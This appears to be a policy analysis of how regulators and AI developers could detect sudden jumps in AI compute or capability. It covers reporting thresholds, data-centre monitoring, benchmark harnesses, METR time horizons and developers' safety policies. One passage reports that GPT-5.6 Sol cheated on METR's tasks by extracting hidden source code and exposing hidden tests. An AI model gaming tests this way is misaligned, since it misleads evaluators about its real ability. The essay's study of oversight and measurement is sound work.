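Distillation, which uses the outputs of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student," raises a different problem. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a company could train a teacher above a legal threshold, never release it, and sell a student whose own training run falls below it. They estimate that distillation and other ways of reusing models can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about a factor of ten. The evidence comes mostly from older and smaller models, in experiments that weren't designed to measure this, so the reduction for a frontier model could be quite different. Counting the teacher's full compute towards every student would prevent this kind of avoidance, but if one teacher had ten students, each would be counted as using at least as much compute as the teacher.

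Finally, a count of training compute excludes the computation used when a model is run. A model can often do better if it works longer on each question or makes many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model can reach the same performance with one-hundredth of the training compute if it uses roughly 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer, and that larger trade-offs are possible in mathematics and programming. A company could therefore get much better results from an existing model without any further training.

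### Testing the trend on real models

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI's September summary gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and used about 4.6 × 10^26, or 23 times as much. Growth of 5× a year over those 23 months gives a factor of 22, so Grok 3 was not a jump. Growth of 4× or 6× a year would give factors of 14 or 31, which lie on either side of the actual 23, so in that sense the result would be the same. But the result depends on the estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 used a third as much compute as estimated, Grok 3 was about eight months ahead of a 5×-a-year trend starting from GPT-4.

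Grok 3 used about nine times as much training compute as Gemini Ultra, the largest earlier model with a public estimate (5 × 10^25 FLOP). But Grok 3 came 14 months later and was only about two months ahead of trend.

Public estimates become scarce after that. Epoch AI's September summary still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, although parts of the summary were out of date. There appear to be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP would be normal in December 2026. Someone may have trained a model of that size or one several times larger, and outsiders could not directly tell which. The claim that growth is still 5× a year is presumably based mostly on older models.

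The most recent clear outliers are from 2017, when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Epoch AI found nothing of similar scale until Google's language model Meena in 2020. The AlphaGo systems' simulated games were a form of synthetic data, so a count of training compute that left out synthetic data would have missed most of the best-known jump. Both systems played only Go, so the jump in compute did not bring a comparable jump in general capability.

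### GPT-5 and falling compute

A newer model can also use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less. Earlier versions had each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

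Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. In a rough illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and new post-training methods could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a larger model, but that would have required more experiments and data while competitors were catching up. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. A government that watched only for record training runs would have had no warning of this improvement.

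The amounts are uncertain, though the order is probably right. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. But at the cost per operation that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly three times as much.

Whether compute rose or fell also depends on what is counted. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, since the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

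GPT-5 also casts doubt on Pistillo and Villalobos's suggestion that regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculated that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's error by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. The threshold is sensible if the extra training resembles the original, but in Epoch AI's illustration, the post-training that made a tenfold saving possible uses only 10% as much compute as the pre-training, so a regulator using the 15% rule would ignore it.

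### A rule of four times the largest previous run

A law could require a developer to report any run that uses more than four times the compute of its largest previous run. The rule would be easy to understand, and the developer could apply it before training starts. Whether it identifies jumps would depend on how often the developer trains.

| Time since largest previous run | Rise if exactly on a 5× trend | Report under the 4× rule? | Rise needed to be six months ahead of trend |
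|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5× | No | 3.3× |
| 6 months | 2.2× | No | 5× |
| 12 months | 5× | Yes | 11× |
| 24 months | 25× | Yes | 56× |

If two companies both increase their training compute fivefold a year, one that trains a record model once a year has to report every time, even if its progress is ordinary, while one that trains a record model twice a year never has to. At that growth rate, a company has to report if its record models are more than about ten months apart. This cutoff depends on the growth rate. If compute grew fourfold a year, a company training annually would be exactly at the threshold.

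Frequent training could also hide a real acceleration. If a developer made three training runs in a year, each using 3.9 times as much compute as the one before, the final run would use 59 times as much as the last run of the previous year, yet the developer would have no jump to report. The two intermediate runs would add only about a third to the cost of the final one, and the developer could sell those models too.

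By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would not have had to report GPT-4.5 under this rule, because it used about 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o, the company's largest earlier model with a published estimate. GPT-5 and Grok 4 would not have triggered a report either, despite the shift to post-training. xAI would have had to report Grok 3, which used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, released only six months earlier, although this was not a large jump for the field as a whole.

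A better rule would take the date into account and compare the run with the field's record. For example, a developer might have to report any run more than ten times as large as the largest run anyone had completed a year earlier. If the largest runs grow 5× a year, a run at that threshold would be about five months ahead of the trend. A developer could not avoid reporting by splitting the increase into smaller steps, and a company that only caught up with the leaders would not have to report. A separate rule could cover companies that are new to models of this size. Applying the main rule would require knowing the field's record, which nobody outside the companies currently does. A regulator could compile it from confidential filings and publish only the resulting threshold.

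### Would chips or data centres give earlier warning?

Large data centres are much easier to see than training runs. Epoch AI tracks these data centres with satellite images and building permits, and estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. A government can therefore estimate well in advance how much compute could become available.

The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the whole site trained one model for three months at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nine times the estimate for Grok 4 but close to what a 5× trend would predict for the end of 2026. A run ten times larger would need the equivalent of ten such sites for three months, or two and a half for a year. Satellite images could therefore help rule out a jump that large,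 provided analysts had found all the large sites.

They are much less useful for a fourfold jump. A developer could produce one by running the same site for a year instead of three months. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from longer runs, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The developer could also move chips from experiments to the final run. If final runs take 10% of a company's research compute, raising that share to 40% would quadruple their compute without new chips.

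Rapid growth in chips can also wrongly suggest a jump in training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023, then slowed to about 2.5× a year. Among models with public compute estimates, no training run far above the trend followed the 2023 surge. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Yet OpenAI's main new model of 2025 used less training compute than the one before it. The company also needed chips to run experiments and serve around a billion users.

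Even linking a data center to a particular model can be difficult. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, so the largest single site does not set a firm upper limit on the compute used in a training run.

### What outsiders can verify

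*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined compute rules in the EU and the United States, including a since-revoked US executive order, and Britain's voluntary testing. All relied on figures from the developers, without an independent technical check.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical place to start. They already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but each provider sees only its own share of a training run. The records also don't cover developers that own their hardware, such as xAI, which trained Grok 4 in its own data centre. Software can help identify which jobs are AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work.

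Electricity use offers a rougher check. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An inspector with only the electricity figure could work back to the chip-hours using the same assumptions. At 30–50% utilisation, those chip-hours would give between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26. The uncertainty in utilisation alone is equivalent to almost four months of growth at 5× a year. The inspector would also need to know that the site was training one model rather than running experiments or answering users' questions. Ansari found no published study of how often other work is misidentified as AI training when power use is monitored.

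Financial disclosures can help catch false reports, but they are less useful for giving a warning because they arrive months after the training and cover a company's total spending. Denain and Wu could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies published their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They hope for similar figures if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public.

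Chips that counted their own operations would measure training compute more directly. H100s already have performance counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. In the meantime, a regulator could require developers to keep their training logs, then check the logs against chip records and electricity bills. This could expose a large understatement of compute, but probably not one as small as a few months' growth.

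## What would count as a jump in capability?

Outsiders can check capability more easily than compute, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. But the results depend on the measurement scale, the scoring rules and the software around the model, so how impressive a model looks can vary widely from one test to another.

### Single benchmarks

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve:

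P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

P is the share of tasks a model gets right, C is its capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 0.2, gaining 5 units of capability raises that model's score to 73%, but raises a weak model's score only from 1% to just under 3%, and a strong model's from 95% to 98%. Steady progress in capability can therefore look like a jump when scores are near 50% and like stagnation when they are near 0% or 100%.

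Odds avoid this problem. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, or P / (1 − P). On this curve, the same gain in capability always multiplies the odds by the same factor (here about 2.7).

The choice matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and Astra reached 62.7% six weeks later.

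Between March and July, the record rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month. At that rate, Astra's 32.5-point gain would have taken more than four months, so Astra was about three months ahead of trend. Measured in odds, Astra was slightly behind trend. The odds had risen 86-fold in four months, which implies a 4.5-fold rise over the next six weeks, but they rose only 3.9-fold. Neither calculation is strong evidence, because two earlier scores are a poor basis for a trend and an efficiency score is not quite a success rate. Still, the score doubling in six weeks doesn't by itself establish a jump.

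Astra also scored 99.9% on the same benchmark. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the task to a model and carries out its actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness.

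OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed those two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining. That multiplied its odds by 4.0, slightly more than Astra's gain over Claude Opus 5 on the Standard harness. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with its result.

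Many news reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had printed the comparison itself. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

ARC Prize considers Astra a step change. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, it expected models to keep needing more actions than people, but Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels. This suggests that the result surprised ARC Prize, although a numerical forecast would be better evidence. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

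### A combined index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same kind of curve to many tests at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link the tests they took. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so an odd result on any one has a limited effect.

The most famous step in the index's record came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. The record rose from 130.0 to 135.9, 12 weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set the previous one. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen by 3.3 points a year, so o1-preview's 5.9-point gain equaled about 1.8 years of progress. At the later rate of 15 points a year, the same gain would equal about five months.

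Time ahead of trend also deducts the 12 weeks that passed:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Record holders from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 19 months |
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 9 months |
| Best scores before April 2024 | 8 | 6 months |
| Best scores after April 2024 | 15 | 2 months |

The rate for non-reasoning models comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier trend. The rates on either side of April 2024 come from another Epoch AI analysis, which extends the index back to December 2021. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The 3.3-point rate depends on its starting point, GPT-4. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead, later progress would look slow and the next record would look like a larger jump.

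Nobody in September 2024 could have known the 15-point rate, because it depends on models released after o1-preview. o1-preview was at least six months ahead of the other three baselines. It was therefore a jump by the standards available at the time, but it is much less of one if it is now treated as the start of a faster trend.

Measurement error widens the range further. OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on the same day. Epoch AI's frontier table lists its score as 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. At the 8-point rate, that interval puts o1-mini about two to nine months ahead of trend.

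Astra looks ordinary on this index. Epoch AI gives it 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. Growth of 14 points a year would have produced 165, so Astra was less than two months ahead of that pace. This is compatible with a real jump on ARC-AGI-3, because progress in one narrow skill has less effect on a broad index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* addresses this by recalculating models' scores from tests in a single field, such as software engineering. The cybersecurity version also adds tests that the general index leaves out. A regulator worried about one kind of attack would want the narrow index, although it uses fewer tests, so a flaw in any one of them affects the score more.

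An index can also leave open whether progress jumped or changed slope. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR's November 2026 assessment estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone would also fit a single step at Claude Mythos, an especially capable model family, with the same slope before and after. The unreleased models rule out that reading. An informal post in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits the data quite well with both a jump at Mythos and a later slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one.

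The public could not test the models needed to tell a step from an acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report.

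### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has more natural units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. In simplified form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

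A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours or do everything a person does in that time.

Equal multiples on this scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Difficulty barely changed as task length went from about 2 minutes to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

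This could create false jumps. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Most of that rise was across the flat stretch, where a small improvement in a model greatly lengthens its horizon. This could explain part of the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to October 2024, though Fithian does not make that claim.

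Long tasks cause a different problem. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Models now solve some of the hardest tasks, which leaves too few failures to show where their limit lies. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months before, but the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months and the earlier record was exactly 6 hours, Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from three months behind trend to about a year ahead. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

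A forecast written in advance helps a little in judging whether a result is a jump. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The record was then about 5 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, with a horizon of 12 hours. That was still below her forecast for December, but it covered more than half of the doublings she expected all year. She came to see the forecast as much too conservative, though she warned against taking the 12 hours literally.

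In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) similarly compared progress with his earlier expectations. He had thought a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 was plausible if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's horizon was about 3 hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than in 2024, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185, but that there had been no very large jump.

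The scoring rule can matter more than the model. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its usual harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests. METR tried three ways of scoring these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
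|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, entirely because of a choice about scoring. At a doubling every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring honest work but could understate what a model could do for someone who didn't care how it reached a goal. METR considered none of the estimates robust.

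It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess a model in general but a weak way to look for jumps, because it assumes that the new model probably follows the trend.

METR published a further update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were improving quickly at tasks relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results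 useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A jump in programming ability could therefore leave these other abilities almost unchanged.

Some critics doubt that the underlying scale measures much of practical importance. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Errors in the human times matter less for identifying jumps than for measuring absolute levels. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But errors that vary with task length could still create an apparent jump or hide a real one.

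The gap between test tasks and real work is more serious. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds 80%-success horizons of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes on Google's. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict, so a jump on the chart need not mean a jump in what a company's staff can hand over to a model.

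### A possible break in cyber capability

Cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide the clearest recent case of a government body finding models above the trend it had estimated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By early 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was under five months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

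The choice of doubling time matters even over six months, in which a horizon that doubles every eight months grows 1.7-fold and one that doubles every five grows 2.3-fold. An analyst using the older eight-month estimate would have flagged a jump sooner, but some of the excess would have come from the outdated baseline. The two models were also above the faster trend, so the revision alone can't explain their results.

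AISI nevertheless said it was "too early to tell" whether a new trend had begun. Two models are too few to distinguish a one-off rise from a faster trend, but waiting for more would leave less time to prepare. An agency could reasonably warn network operators about the two models immediately, without yet saying whether the growth rate has changed.

### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

Before reasoning models, the debate about jumps was mainly about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of training compute, until scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities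 emerge this way, a company could train a model slightly larger than its last and find a dangerous ability that earlier tests gave no sign of.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that requires the exact answer then gives

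accuracy = p^L

while a test that counts mistakes gives an average of L × (1 − p). With five tokens, and a p that improves by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, the two scores behave very differently:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact answers | Average mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

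The mistakes decrease at a steady rate, but the exact-answer score stays low and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement was smooth. They also made abilities in image models appear suddenly by choosing harsher metrics.

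Small tests can also make gradual progress look like a jump. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. On a test of 10,000, it would probably get about ten right, and its developer would know that the ability had begun to appear.

The strongest reply is that people often care about the all-or-nothing metric. Jason Wei argued in a 2023 blog post that users want an exact answer for many tasks. A program that almost breaks into a bank's computer systems is much less dangerous than one that succeeds. Even if the underlying progress were smooth, the practical change would be just as abrupt, though a developer that tracked the right measure might see it coming.

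Some later results are also hard to explain by scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) trained models of several sizes and compared them by loss instead of compute. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved, even with a metric that gives partial credit. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. At some sizes, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not. The share that succeeded changed gradually with size, but any one run could look like a breakthrough. A frontier developer usually trains its largest model once, so the one result it sees may be lucky or unlucky.

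Researchers have become better at predicting when abilities will appear, within limits. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, they could then predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If training compute grows 5× a year, that gives about ten months' notice. The method works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

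The dispute affects which jumps a company could honestly call unexpected. A sharp rise in a pass rate is weak evidence of surprise if the company had records of steadily improving partial scores and didn't extrapolate them. The surprise would be easier to believe if even the partial scores were flat, as they were in some of Du and colleagues' tests.

### Did the model change, or the test?

An apparent jump between two models can come from a better prompt, new tools, a more generous scoring rule or a different set of tasks. METR believes, for example, that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model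 and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

Changes in test coverage are harder to spot. METR did not re-estimate pre-2023 models when it revised its tasks in January 2026, so the growth rates before and after the revision cannot be compared over the whole period. Adding hard tasks also lets a model show ability that the old test could not measure. If a record rises on the day the tasks change, the only safe comparison is to test the old models on the new tasks too.

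The same idea works for harnesses. A tester can run the old and new models in both the old and new harness, which gives four results. Suppose a company announces a rise from 20% to 80%, and the full set looks like this:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% |
| New model | 30% | 80% |

The announced rise multiplies the odds of success by 16. The new model improves the odds 1.7-fold with the old harness and fourfold with the new one. No single share of the gain is the correct one to credit to the model, because it makes better use of the new harness than its predecessor does. Still, the four results show that the model alone did not produce the 16-fold gain.

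For Astra and Sol, one of the four scores is missing. ARC Prize has published both of Astra's scores and Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, but OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol with the better settings comes from the public games, a different set. The missing run would probably be affordable, since ARC Prize's Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each.

A gain from a harness still matters to anyone worried about misuse, because the model can now do more. But the gain began when the harness improved, and it may apply equally to models the company released months earlier. OpenAI's two settings were already standard in its own products, so Sol's users had the stronger version before the benchmark measured it.

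## What changes do AI developers' own safety policies treat as large enough to act on?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that sets out what the company will do as its models become more capable. These policies began as voluntary promises, although some laws now require companies to publish them. The first versions set simple numerical triggers, such as requiring new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. All three companies have since dropped those numbers, and their current triggers depend much more on the company's judgement.

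### The early testing intervals

Each company originally used a multiple of effective compute to decide when to retest its models for dangerous capabilities. To see what the multiples meant in practice, suppose training compute grows 5× a year and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Effective compute then grows about 14× a year.

| Policy | Test again after a rise of | Time taken at 14× a year | Limit on further tuning |
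|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 6 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | 3 months | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 8 months | 3 months |

OpenAI chose a small multiple to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also called for tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough, regardless of compute.

Anthropic combined its testing interval with a safety margin. It wanted its tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model just below the warning threshold could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind also planned to set its warning thresholds early enough to cover the gap between tests.

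Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets limits in calendar months for improvements that add little or no training compute, such as fine-tuning and better tools, because the company had no precise way to estimate their effect.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. It had also found that the three-month limit pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It therefore extended the limit to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts.

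Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has no compute interval. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Google DeepMind also replaced its compute multiple with a promise to test regularly.

OpenAI dropped the 2× rule in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It also tests minor updates and distilled models that are unexpectedly more capable. This last condition is the closest any of the three policies comes to a trigger for an unexpected jump, but OpenAI didn't specify how large the increase must be or what baseline to use for the expected capability. Employees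 could therefore disagree about whether an update met the condition, with no recorded forecast to check it against.

### Triggers based on the pace of progress

The policies also contain triggers for an acceleration in progress, because a company whose models speed up its own research could make several years of progress before its safeguards caught up. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

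The second case requires "double the rate of progress". If effective compute normally grows b-fold in a year, doubling the rate means growth of

b × b = b²

in a year. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples its compute and triples its algorithmic efficiency every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate it would grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

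Anthropic has changed the baseline since it first wrote the rule. Version 2.2 used the average for 2018–2024, which Anthropic estimated at 35× a year, so doubling that pace meant growth of about 1,000× in one year. The current version doesn't use a fixed period. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.

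This makes the result depend on when AI began to contribute significantly. Suppose a company's capability index rose by 8 points a year until 2024, then by 15 points a year, and now rises by 28. If AI contributed little during the 15-point period, that period is the baseline and the pace has risen 1.9-fold, just short of the threshold. If AI was already contributing significantly by then, the baseline is 8 points and the pace has risen 3.5-fold. This distinction matters for Anthropic. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, but it also thought its models had been important in sustaining the faster trend.

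In July, Anthropic also ruled out counting AI tools that only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and the speedup from AI could go on cancelling out, whereas it wants to detect the start of self-reinforcing progress. A company could therefore automate much of its research without reaching the threshold, as long as its models improved no faster than before.

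OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar triggers with different baselines:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in pace | 2× | 5× | "Substantially" faster |
| Baseline | Expected rate and fastest extended rate, both without significant AI help | 2024 | Historical rates |
| Duration | No minimum, and an expected doubling counts | Several months | No minimum |
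| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement | The model has contributed to AI development |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google DeepMind |

OpenAI's example of the 5× increase is a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because the pace must last for months. Its alternative, a leading indicator, is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

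OpenAI's lower level, "High", covers a model that is as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, again compared with 2024. This threshold measures how much a model helps researchers rather than how fast progress is, and the two can differ widely. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express, while METR estimated that progress had sped up only 1.9-fold. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

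OpenAI may have changed these levels since. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

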